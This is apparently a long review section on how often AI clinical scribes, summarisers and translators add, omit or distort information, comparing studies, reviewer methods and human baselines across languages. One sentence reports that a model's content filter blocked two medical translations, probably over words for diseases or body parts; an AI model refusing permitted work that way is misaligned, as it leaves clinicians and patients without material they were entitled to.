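Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) published the most recent of these measurements, and one of the most detailed, in *One note in three*. They work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that scribes need evaluation. They used none of Composo's products in the study and have published their prompts and all their findings.

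Three commercial scribes, labeled A, B and C, produced 565 notes from 142 consultations. The consultations were 57 mock British primary care visits, 45 simulated American clinic visits and 40 scenarios written by the research team. The scribes produced most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. Scribe A worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, while the other two worked from audio.

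Language models then did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. The three models accepted 618 candidates, about 10% of those reviewed.

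By that standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The rate was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, because the scribes received the consultations in different ways. The table shows the six largest groups of findings.

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | The doctor prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gives half that dose. |
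| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible. The note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis. The note contains the advice but no diagnosis. |
| Invented date | 44 | 17 | Pain that "started yesterday" begins on 9 August 2026. |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation produces a note with findings from a physical examination. |
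| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still has to book appears as performed that day. |

Some of these errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In one of the telephone consultations, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

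Another failure did not fit any published category. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but notes from two scribes recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. Every word had a basis in the conversation, so a reviewer who only searched the transcript for "thumb" would have found support for the error.

The count of 618 includes many duplicates, because different searches often found the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. The error rate may also have been inflated because the scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the name, sex and date. Even with invented identities and dates excluded, 24.8% of notes contained an error. The rate also varied with the consultations used. It was 43% for the British visits but only 14% for a small set of scenarios written by someone who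 didn't know what errors the team was looking for.

### How the reviewer's instruction changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their method affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates again. They kept the evidence and settings the same but instructed the model to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even over something minor or arguable. They call this instruction "lenient" because it makes a candidate error easier to accept, which makes the review stricter on the scribe.

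| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

One could therefore report that about a quarter of the same notes contain an error, or that nearly all of them do. Replacing one strict reviewer with another from a different developer roughly doubled the share of notes judged faulty. Using a whole panel instead of Claude Opus 5 alone barely changed that share.

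The strict figure of 27.8% is probably too low, though 96.5% is not the true rate either. Two clinicians, one from outside the research team, reviewed a sample without knowing the panel's verdicts. They agreed that 32 of the 33 candidates the panel had accepted were errors. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the sample to be real errors, although these came from candidates the panel had rated important. The clinicians may have been too ready to call any candidate an error, since they upheld 45 of the 46 they saw.

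Suppliers' error rates are hard to use because they depend on how errors are measured. Fox and colleagues note that NHS England requires hospitals to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions but gives no standard for measuring them. They also cite a scribe vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's notes, while clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

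### Is a reasonable inference a hallucination?

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that researchers overstate hallucination rates because they treat a clinical note as a summary. In their view, a doctor writing a note interprets what the patient said, translating it into medical terms and drawing conclusions from it. They work at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and would benefit from a lower hallucination rate.

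They tested the argument on notes that a language model had written from 100 consultations. An *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to compare an output with its source and report errors, flagged every claim that nobody had explicitly stated, an average of 35.2% of claims. A second version of the judge, which had access to medical reference sources and accepted paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference", flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The similar averages are some evidence that clinicians apply standards close to those of the second version, but the annotators and the judge may have flagged different claims.

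In a sample consultation from Vachhani and colleagues, a man who takes ibuprofen every day describes a burning pain in his stomach. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders tests, but does not name a diagnosis. The AI's note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. The paper discusses ten claims from this case that the first judge rejected and the second accepted. Five only change the wording, such as "emesis" for vomiting or "lisinopril" for Zestril, a brand of the same drug. The first judge was wrong to reject those, because a reworded claim is still faithful if it means the same thing.

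The other five are inferences, including both diagnoses. The case for accepting them is that most doctors would draw the same conclusions, and a note without an assessment is less useful to the next doctor. Vachhani and colleagues also worry that training models to avoid every inference will make the notes literal but incomplete.

The case for a strict reading is that the next doctor cannot tell who made the inference. The man's doctor said only that he needed tests. A colleague who reads "peptic ulcer disease" in the note will assume the doctor reached that conclusion, and might stop looking for another cause. In leaving scribes outside device law, the MHRA also assumes that a scribe isn't intended to add information beyond what was discussed.

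The sample note also shows how easily an inference can become an invention. The man says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, and nobody asked him how much he smoked. The doctor never mentioned a referral, but the second judge also accepted the note's suggestion to refer the man to a specialist if his symptoms persisted, reasoning that this is standard care. The same sentence in the note suggests an endoscopy, and under the judge's own rules, a procedure nobody mentioned must count as a hallucination.

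A strict reading that still allows changes of wording is better for an AI that may only restate, because a clinician can add the diagnosis when reviewing the draft. On that reading, the rate in this study is between 9.1% and 35.2%, but Vachhani and colleagues don't report how many of the disputed claims across all 100 notes were inferences.

### Why the share of omissions varies

People who review AI notes usually find that most errors are omissions. Omissions made up 54% and 83% of errors for the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested. Fox and colleagues cite two other studies, in which the share was 76% for five scribes and 86% for ChatGPT-4, but they found only 23% in their own census.

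Part of the explanation is that the census panel accepted only 6% of the proposed omissions, compared with 32% of the candidates that concerned a wrong dose or measurement and 25% of those that concerned fabricated content. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding what counts as an omission takes judgement. The panel also rejected a proposed omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections that the team examined.

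But strict reviewing can't explain most of the gap. In the sample of 115 notes, omissions made up about 31% of candidates, so even a panel that accepted everything would have reported a share far below 54%. The search itself must have produced relatively few omissions. Only one of the eleven targeted searches was for omissions, while most of the others were for commission errors. A model also ran the searches, and a companion study by the same firm found that language models are poor at detecting omissions.

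Human reviewers can have the opposite bias. In the ChatGPT-4 study, experts scored each note against a list of facts it should contain, so every missing fact counted as an error. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*. Reviewers in the study by Biro and colleagues simply looked for problems in the draft and counted 2.9 per note.

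The type of task also matters. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), an AI scribe used both vision and audio to record patients' medication in simulated interviews. It made 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, and 36 of them were commission errors, such as a wrong drug name or strength.

As with interpreters' errors, a rate is more informative than a share. In the census, 15.4% of notes had an omission, compared with 18% in the study by Taylor and colleagues, so the census gives little reason to think that newer scribes omit less.

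### Notes written by people

Human notes contain errors too, but the census includes none to compare with the AI scribes' notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians' notes average at least one error and four omissions. Those rates are no better than the 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per AI-written note in their own study, but different reviewers produced the two sets of figures.

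*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared two notes for each of 97 recordings of clinic visits from October 2024. Suki's AI scribe wrote one, and a doctor who had not been at the visit wrote the other from the same recording. Reviewers who did not know which was which reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but slightly less accurate, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%. The study has ties to Suki. Reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question about hallucination, so the 20% may include inferences that most doctors would consider legitimate.

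*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller comparison of 18 pairs, found the same trade-off, with AI notes scoring higher for thoroughness and slightly lower for accuracy. In the largest comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, thirty raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen people on five standard cases. The AI notes had lower average scores on every measure of quality.

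AI summaries of written records seem to have a different weakness, incompleteness. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and GPT-4o, running inside Epic's records system, wrote the other. Raters scored the two types about equally for correctness but found the AI summaries less complete. Both raters trusted 85% of the AI summaries and 96% of the doctors'.

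The raters reported no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They did not have the full chart, so a plausible hallucination would have looked like any other statement. A doctor who receives a discharge summary from another hospital often lacks the full chart too.

Doctors also did better in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), a study of the notes emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to a ward. Reviewers scored the doctors' notes 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the AI's 4.52. Together, the comparisons suggest that doctors also add and omit information, but that AI has usually been somewhat less accurate.

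### Summaries for families

All of these summaries were for clinicians, who can at least recognize an implausible claim. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han et al., 2026) studied summaries for parents. In July 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o mini summarize the progress notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Eight cardiologists and ten parents of other heart patients rated the summaries from 1 to 4. The study doesn't report how many errors the summaries contained.

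The parents rated the summaries' helpfulness at about 3.3 on average, and the cardiologists rated it at about 3.0. The cardiologists gave the summaries 3.2 for accuracy and 3.0 for completeness. Parents found some summaries very helpful that cardiologists considered unhelpful, so a family's satisfaction is not good evidence that a summary is faithful. The prompt asked for a reading level of about age 11 to 14, but the summaries were closer to the level of a 16-year-old.

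## Errors in AI translation of clinical text

The second half of the nurse's request, translating the page into Spanish, is easier to grade than the first because a translation shouldn't leave anything out. In several studies, the same reviewers also checked professional translations of the same text, so the AI's errors can be compared with those of human translators.

The accuracy of AI translation depends most on the language. In Spanish, AI translations have scored about as well as professional ones. In Somali, 92% of the passages translated by one hospital's software contained errors that could affect care.

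### Software that can only translate

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) measured that rate at Seattle Children's Hospital in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. The hospital had considered a general large language model and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is built only to translate. Language staff preferred Azure after a small trial with two sets of instructions per language. The hospital's informatics leaders also strongly preferred it, because they feared that a general model would hallucinate in text meant for patients.

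That choice makes the study a good test of a restate-only restriction. Azure AI Translator can't answer a parent's question or comply with a request for a diagnosis, so the restriction doesn't depend on a label or a prompt. But it still composes every sentence of the translation, and nothing in its design guarantees that each sentence will mean the same as the original.

The researchers divided 34 sets of discharge instructions the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024 into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. The software and professional translators each translated the sections into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. Other professional translators, two per language, scored the results without knowing which version was which. The same person scored both versions of a given set, so a harsh scorer would have lowered the scores of both.

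The researchers scored errors for severity from 1 to 5 and classed a score of 1, 2 or 3 as clinically impactful. The table shows some of their examples, which they chose to illustrate the scale. They did not note whether the software or a professional made each error.

| Score | Source | Translation | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (harms the patient) | A child who feels unwell needs rescue and controller medicines | No mention of the medicines | Omission |
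| 1 (harms the patient) | Check the position of the nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach | Check the position of the "test tube" | Distortion |
| 2 (impairs care) | Expect "changes in sensation" after surgery | Expect "changes in poetry" | Distortion |
| 3 (delays care) | Call the cardiologist if the child is limping | An unintelligible word in place of "limping" | Omission, in effect |
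| 4 (unclear effect) | Call the doctor about lethargy | Call the doctor about excessive sleeping | Slight distortion |

The software and the professionals had the same rate of clinically impactful errors per section in Spanish, but the software's rate was far higher in the other three languages.

| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole sets with an impactful error: AI | Whole sets: professional |
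|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

A family takes home the whole set, so the last two columns are closer to what a patient would experience. Even in Spanish, about one in four of the software's sets contained an impactful error. The software and the professionals each had ten faulty Spanish sections, but the software's were spread over eight sets and the professionals' over four. That gap could easily be due to chance, though 34 sets are too few to rule out a real difference.

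The researchers also tested whether the software was *noninferior*, meaning that its average score was not 0.2 points or more below the professionals' on the five-point scale. In Spanish, it passed for adequacy (accuracy and completeness) and severity of errors, narrowly missed for meaning, and was clearly worse for fluency. In the other three languages, it failed on every measure.

The study shows that software that only translates can still lose or garble instructions that matter to a child's care. Because it scored errors by severity and not by type, it leaves open whether the dedicated translator avoided the invented content that the informatics leaders feared.

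### General language models in Spanish

General models have also done well in Spanish. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, had GPT-4o translate 20 real sets of paediatric instructions on 2 August 2024. Three professional medical translators compared its translations with human ones using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scoring system.

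Under MQM, a reviewer marks every error in a translation and records its type and severity. The types under accuracy include additions, omissions and mistranslations, which are close to the three categories for summaries. Other types cover terminology, grammar and style. Each error costs penalty points. A common scale charges 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, although projects can set their own weights. A simple version of the score is:

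score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

An average MQM score can look excellent even when one patient in 20 receives a dangerous instruction. Suppose the woman's page of instructions is 200 words long and the Spanish version loses the "not" before ibuprofen. On the common scale, that critical error carries 25 penalty points, or 12.5 per 100 words, so the page scores 87.5. If 19 other pages of the same length were perfect, the average for all 20 would be 99.4.

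Ray and colleagues decided in advance to treat GPT-4o's and professionals' translations as equivalent if their average scores differed by less than 5 points. The difference was 1.6 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.5. The margin was fairly generous, since 5 points would equal two major errors on a 200-word page on the common scale. The secondary results are more reassuring, because GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations than the professionals and reviewers preferred its version in 52% of their ratings.

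In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) refined a prompt on small batches of instructions, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 that doctors in a Boston emergency department had written in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on every measure.

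One reviewer scored one translation low enough to trigger a second look because it rendered "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral". The team decided that the term was acceptable and that the disagreement reflected regional vocabulary. If none of 100 translations had an unacceptable error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no human translations for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the same reviewers would have found fault with a professional's translations.

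*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese but were less accurate in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate than Google Translate, especially in Chinese and Russian. Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less.

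At 90% accuracy, a ten-sentence page would contain one inaccurate sentence on average. Most of the inaccuracies were probably minor, since the figure for harm was low.

### Differences between languages

GPT-4o also had trouble with some of the languages that caused problems in Seattle, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to one company's translator. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested the November 2024 version on 20 passages that doctors at a children's hospital had written for families in 2023. The 42 raters were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, with six to eight for each of six languages.

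Compared with professional translators, GPT-4o scored worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, raters gave it an average of 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals, and chose its version as the best only 5% of the time. It also generally scored below the professionals in Arabic and Chinese, but by less. In Spanish and Bengali, the scores were about equal.

The usual explanation for differences in accuracy between languages is that AI developers can collect much more training text from the internet in Spanish than in Somali or Armenian. An older test of Google Translate fits this pattern. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tried 20 common phrases in seven languages. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian, according to figures cited by Wu, Mackey and colleagues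 (2026) in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*.

The quantity of text online can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese has a vast amount and the Seattle software still made impactful errors in half of its Chinese sections. Martos and colleagues point out that machine translation is also weaker between languages with very different sentence structures, such as English and Chinese. Researchers usually class Bengali as underrepresented online, yet GPT-4o matched the professionals in that language. A hospital therefore can't safely infer translation quality from how common a language is, and has to test each language.

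Giving an AI translator a hospital's past translations may not help much either. Seattle Children's supplied its AI translator with documents that professionals had already translated, including 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff compared the output with and without these documents and found an improvement only in Vietnamese. The hospital could not test this in Somali, the language with the most errors, because Microsoft had not enabled the option.

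Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within one, because different people scored each language and a strict Somali reviewer could lower the Somali scores. The professional translations provide a rough check. In Seattle, 13% of the professionals' Somali sections had an impactful error, a lower rate than for Chinese and about the same as for Vietnamese. Unusually strict marking therefore can't explain why the software failed in 92% of Somali sections.

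### Differences between texts and reviewers

Results for the same language can also conflict. In Seattle, 41% of the sections the software translated into Vietnamese had a clinically impactful error. Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors in Vietnamese when they tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024. They cite an earlier study, *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, as finding an unacceptably high error rate in Vietnamese. That study used ChatGPT-3.5 to translate instructions for care after circumcision and information about undescended testicles.

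These studies differed in their texts as well as in the systems they tested. The Seattle researchers translated instructions that families had received, with a median length of 243 words and a maximum of 1,177. Wu and colleagues adapted four sets of instructions from real ones, each 65 to 109 words long. A short text that several doctors have polished offers fewer chances for error than one that a busy doctor has typed, which may contain typing mistakes, missing words and unexplained abbreviations. Wu and colleagues found that abbreviations caused some of the potentially harmful errors that Copilot and Google Translate made in Albanian and Portuguese.

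Many early studies used standardized leaflets, which hospitals have usually edited for clarity. HealthDay (2024) reported on one such test, in which Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 translated 20 paediatric leaflets. Both did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but their Haitian Creole translations had considerable shortcomings even though the source text was standardized.

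Real text doesn't always cause problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received almost perfect scores on free text from an emergency department, while the Seattle software had trouble with instructions that came mostly from templates (27 of the 34 sets). None of these studies had the same system translate real and standardized versions of the same advice, which would be the best way to measure how much the type of text affects the translation.

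The choice of reviewers probably explains some of the remaining differences. Taira and colleagues used volunteer native speakers, whereas the Seattle reviewers were professional translators, who may notice more errors. The Seattle reviewers were demanding, since they found impactful errors in 59% of the sets that other professionals had translated into Chinese. That figure is more useful as a baseline for judging the software's 88% than as evidence that professional translation is unsafe.

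Trained reviewers often disagree about translations. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, agreement between raters was only moderate in five of the six languages. The researchers suggest that linguists may give more weight to completeness and grammar, while clinicians and families may care more about whether the translation preserves the medical meaning. Dialect can also cause disagreement, as in the dispute over "conmoción cerebral".

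### Newer models, without bilingual reviewers

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, March 2026) covers the most recent models tested on written medical text. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 each translated 22 documents about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. Kimi K2's content filter blocked two of the 704 translations, probably because of words for diseases or body parts.

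The researchers had a model translate each text back into English, then compared the result with the original using an automatic measure called LaBSE instead of bilingual reviewers. LaBSE converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores the similarity of the two lists, with 1 as the maximum.

All four models averaged above 0.92 on one automatic measure. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, and the difference between widely and less widely used languages was not statistically significant. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two groups were translated equally well. On another automatic measure, which compares AI translations with professional ones, the widely used languages scored higher (0.88) than the less widely used ones (0.84).

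The study is reasonable evidence that these models convey the general meaning of a leaflet in all eight languages. If the Haitian Creole had been gibberish, the English translated back from it would probably not have resembled the original. The four models also produced similar translations, which would be unlikely if each were making its own large errors. This is encouraging after the poor results for Haitian Creole in 2024, although the texts and measures were different.

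The scores are much weaker evidence about individual instructions. A leaflet with "once a day" where the original has "twice a day" is almost identical to a correct one, so its score would barely fall. Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.987, which also raises doubts about what LaBSE measures. Claude may preserve meaning better than professionals do, but a very literal translation also tends to translate back into nearly the original English, even if it reads badly to a patient.

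The choice of documents and languages also limits what the result shows. Public leaflets are tidier than a doctor's typed instructions, and the models may have seen them and their official translations in training. The eight languages did not include Somali or Armenian. Models from 2026 may well translate Somali discharge instructions far better than the Seattle software did, but these scores can't confirm it.

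### Interpreting speech by machine

In a conversation, an AI has to recognize spoken words before it can translate them, and listeners have little time to notice a mistake. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested the early-2026 version of Google Translate on 14 passages of doctors' speech selected from recorded clinic visits, including every "um" and "okay". An investigator read each passage into the app, while qualified interpreters worked from the original recordings.

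Other professionals translated the results back into English. Researchers compared these versions with the original and passed any with errors to a clinician. The clinician did not know which language was involved or whether the app or an interpreter had done the first translation. The table shows how many of the 14 passages the clinician judged clinically wrong.

| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
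|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one passage, a doctor's phrase "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning", which could confuse a patient about when to take a medicine. In another, an explanation that autoimmune disease means the body attacks itself became advice about "self-prevention". The clinician was fairly tolerant of harmless changes, such as "swelling" in place of "cyst".

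The interpreters had taken four-week courses and none held national certification, so the app was not compared with the most highly qualified interpreters. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinical errors and made linguistic errors in 9 passages, compared with 6 for the app. Feinberg and colleagues caution that this might reflect the individual interpreter, the reviewers or the translation back into English.

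The gap between the app and the interpreters is large, but its size is uncertain. The same 14 passages recur in every language, so the 84 results are not independent. Also, one researcher checked the app's output and another checked the interpreters', and if one was stricter, they would have sent the clinician more errors. The two had agreed well on a sample of 20 passages, so a difference in strictness is less likely to explain the gap.

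*Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) tested an older version of Google Translate between February and April 2023. Clinicians and interpreters acted out a visit for a child with a fever and a respiratory infection, in 109 short paragraphs. The app showed each speaker a transcript of their own words. If the transcript was wrong, the speaker could repeat the paragraph up to twice.

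| Language | Correct at first attempt | Correct after repeats | Paragraphs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.2% | 95.4% | 2 |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Spanish | 76.1% | 93.6% | 4 |
| Mandarin | 84.4% | 87.2% | 12 |
| Urdu | 79.8% | 83.5% | 11 |

The transcript helped only when the app had misrecognized speech. Most errors in Spanish were of this kind, so repeating the paragraph fixed them. In Mandarin and Urdu, the app more often recognized the words correctly but translated them incorrectly. A speaker who knows only one of the languages can't detect these errors. For example, the app translated an Urdu-speaking parent's remark that a child would normally have had "2 or 3 extra" diapers as "between one and 2000 diapers", although the Urdu transcript was correct.

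In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, the app translated a child's congestion as a "traffic jam", which a doctor would probably recognize as a mistake and ask again. It also translated "drinking" as drinking alcohol in Urdu and Mandarin. In Mandarin, it sometimes confused 4 with 10, particularly when the speaker had a Taiwanese dialect, and a wrong number can sound plausible.

The accuracy rates may be lower in real visits. The participants knew they were testing the app, used one low-risk scenario and could read the transcripts. A frightened parent who speaks a regional dialect, or who can't read, might catch fewer errors. But the test is more than three years old, and Google has updated its software since.

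### Hospitals already using it

Use of AI translation is spreading faster than this evidence. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of US physicians already used it or planned to within a year. Pulse Today's *GPs warned against relying on Google Translate amid lack of interpreters* describes a review by University of Limerick researchers, who warned that relying on Google Translate in consultations could put patients at risk. In Australia, Monash Health, whose patients include 45% who speak a language other than English at home, began a trial of real-time translation in ten languages with the company Heidi. Lagonsin (2026) reported in June, in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, that the partners would evaluate the tool as well as develop it.

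*Lost in translation*, a newspaper column published in Ireland on 3 December 2026, presents AI translation as a good news story and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places (Emerson, 2026). Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of its accuracy in an Irish emergency department, so it is unclear what "work" means here. Staff and patients may be satisfied with a conversation in which neither side noticed an error.

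The argument also does not account for differences between languages. St James's Hospital in Dublin booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, most often for Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). In July 2026 the hospital was looking for a technological alternative for urgent conversations and quick questions about patients' medical histories, and it required good medical translation. Answers to those questions would have to be translated from the patient's language into English, the direction in which Google Translate did worse in the 2023 test. Russian had the weakest results of the three languages that Kong and colleagues studied, and none of the studies above tested Ukrainian, Romanian or Polish.

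## Why a model told only to restate departs from its source

A language model writes a summary or a translation in small steps. At each step it calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, then picks one, usually from among the most probable:

P(next word | instructions, source, words written so far)

Everything after the bar is the model's input. The calculation also depends on billions of numbers that the developer set by training the model on other texts, so each word of the output reflects both the source and the training.

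Suppose a model is translating the page for the woman going home with apixaban and has just written "Tome apixabán 5 mg". The next words are very likely to be "dos veces al día", both because the doctor wrote "twice a day" and because the model's training favours the usual schedule for apixaban, which is also twice a day. If the source and the training favoured different words, the output would depend on which had more influence at that step.

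A model restricted to restating is still influenced by both the source text and its training. A restriction stated only in a product label or hospital policy isn't part of the model's input, so it doesn't affect what the model writes. An instruction such as "use only the text provided" is part of the input and may give the source more weight, but it can't switch off the training, which the model also needs to translate into Spanish.

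### Training on summaries that add information

Early neural summarizers learned mainly by imitating human-written *reference summaries*. If those summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support, a model learns to add such claims.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) showed how common this was in a widely used collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Three trained annotators checked five summaries of each of 500 articles, one by the journalist and four by models trained on the collection. The table counts a summary only if all three annotators marked the same kind of error in it.

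| Author of the summary | Any unsupported content | Addition | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Four models (range) | 73.1–79.3% | 63.3–71.5% | 16.9–19.9% |

The journalists' sentences were introductions to the articles, so they often contained facts missing from the rest of the text, such as the year of an election. The models made additions about as often as the journalists did but lacked the journalists' knowledge, and over 90% of the models' additions were false. The journalists' sentences explain the models' distortions less well, since the models distorted the source more than twice as often as the journalists did.

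The same thing could happen with hospital records. A doctor writing a discharge summary may include something she remembers from the bedside but never wrote in the chart. A model trained on pairs of charts and summaries would learn to include such details, even though it has only the chart to work from.

Training has changed since 2020. Developers now usually train a general model on a wide range of texts, then adjust it in *post-training* using examples and judgements of its answers. Some of this work aims directly at faithfulness. *M^2PO* (2025), for instance, describes a way to train translation models on comparisons between better and worse translations, partly to reduce hallucinations and omissions.

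But human-written text can also introduce unsupported claims. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on clinicians' edits to AI drafts of hospital summaries. To simulate these edits, a language model merges the AI's draft with the clinician's version, with instructions to add clinical details found only in the clinician's version. Unless each added detail is checked against the chart, training on these edits could teach the model to add information, just as the BBC summaries did.

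### Learned knowledge that overrides the source

If the woman's page correctly said 2.5 mg, a lower dose that doctors give to some older patients, a model might still write the usual 5 mg because texts about apixaban mention that dose more often. Someone reading only the Spanish would have no reason to suspect an error.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested what happens when a text conflicts with what a model has learned. They first recorded how each of six models answered a question on its own. Then they gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. The conflict made little difference when the models had to copy a sentence from the passage. But when they had to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version)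 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its answer.

Those questions required some paraphrase or inference, as a summary does. Restating a dose is closer to copying, and a test of restating found a much smaller effect. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models short lists of facts to write out as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Some lists were true, and others had real names and dates in the wrong places. On a scale from 1 to 5, an LLM judge rated the output from false lists only 0.05 points less faithful than that from true ones. The gap was 0.18 with a second judge, whose ratings agreed less well with those of human annotators.

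In some clear cases, learned knowledge still overrode the source. Llama 4 Scout was told to use only the facts supplied and preserve every value exactly. But when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote the true date, 1620. A model that makes this change might also replace an unusual dose in a clinical source with the usual one.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models tested followed their source about 94% to 100% of the time when they had only one source and nothing prompted them to recall a competing fact. Some small models do much worse. In *HealthContradict* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B failed to correct a wrong answer to a health question in 66.5% of cases, even when given a correct passage. Meditron3-8B, a related model with extra medical training, failed in 38.3%.

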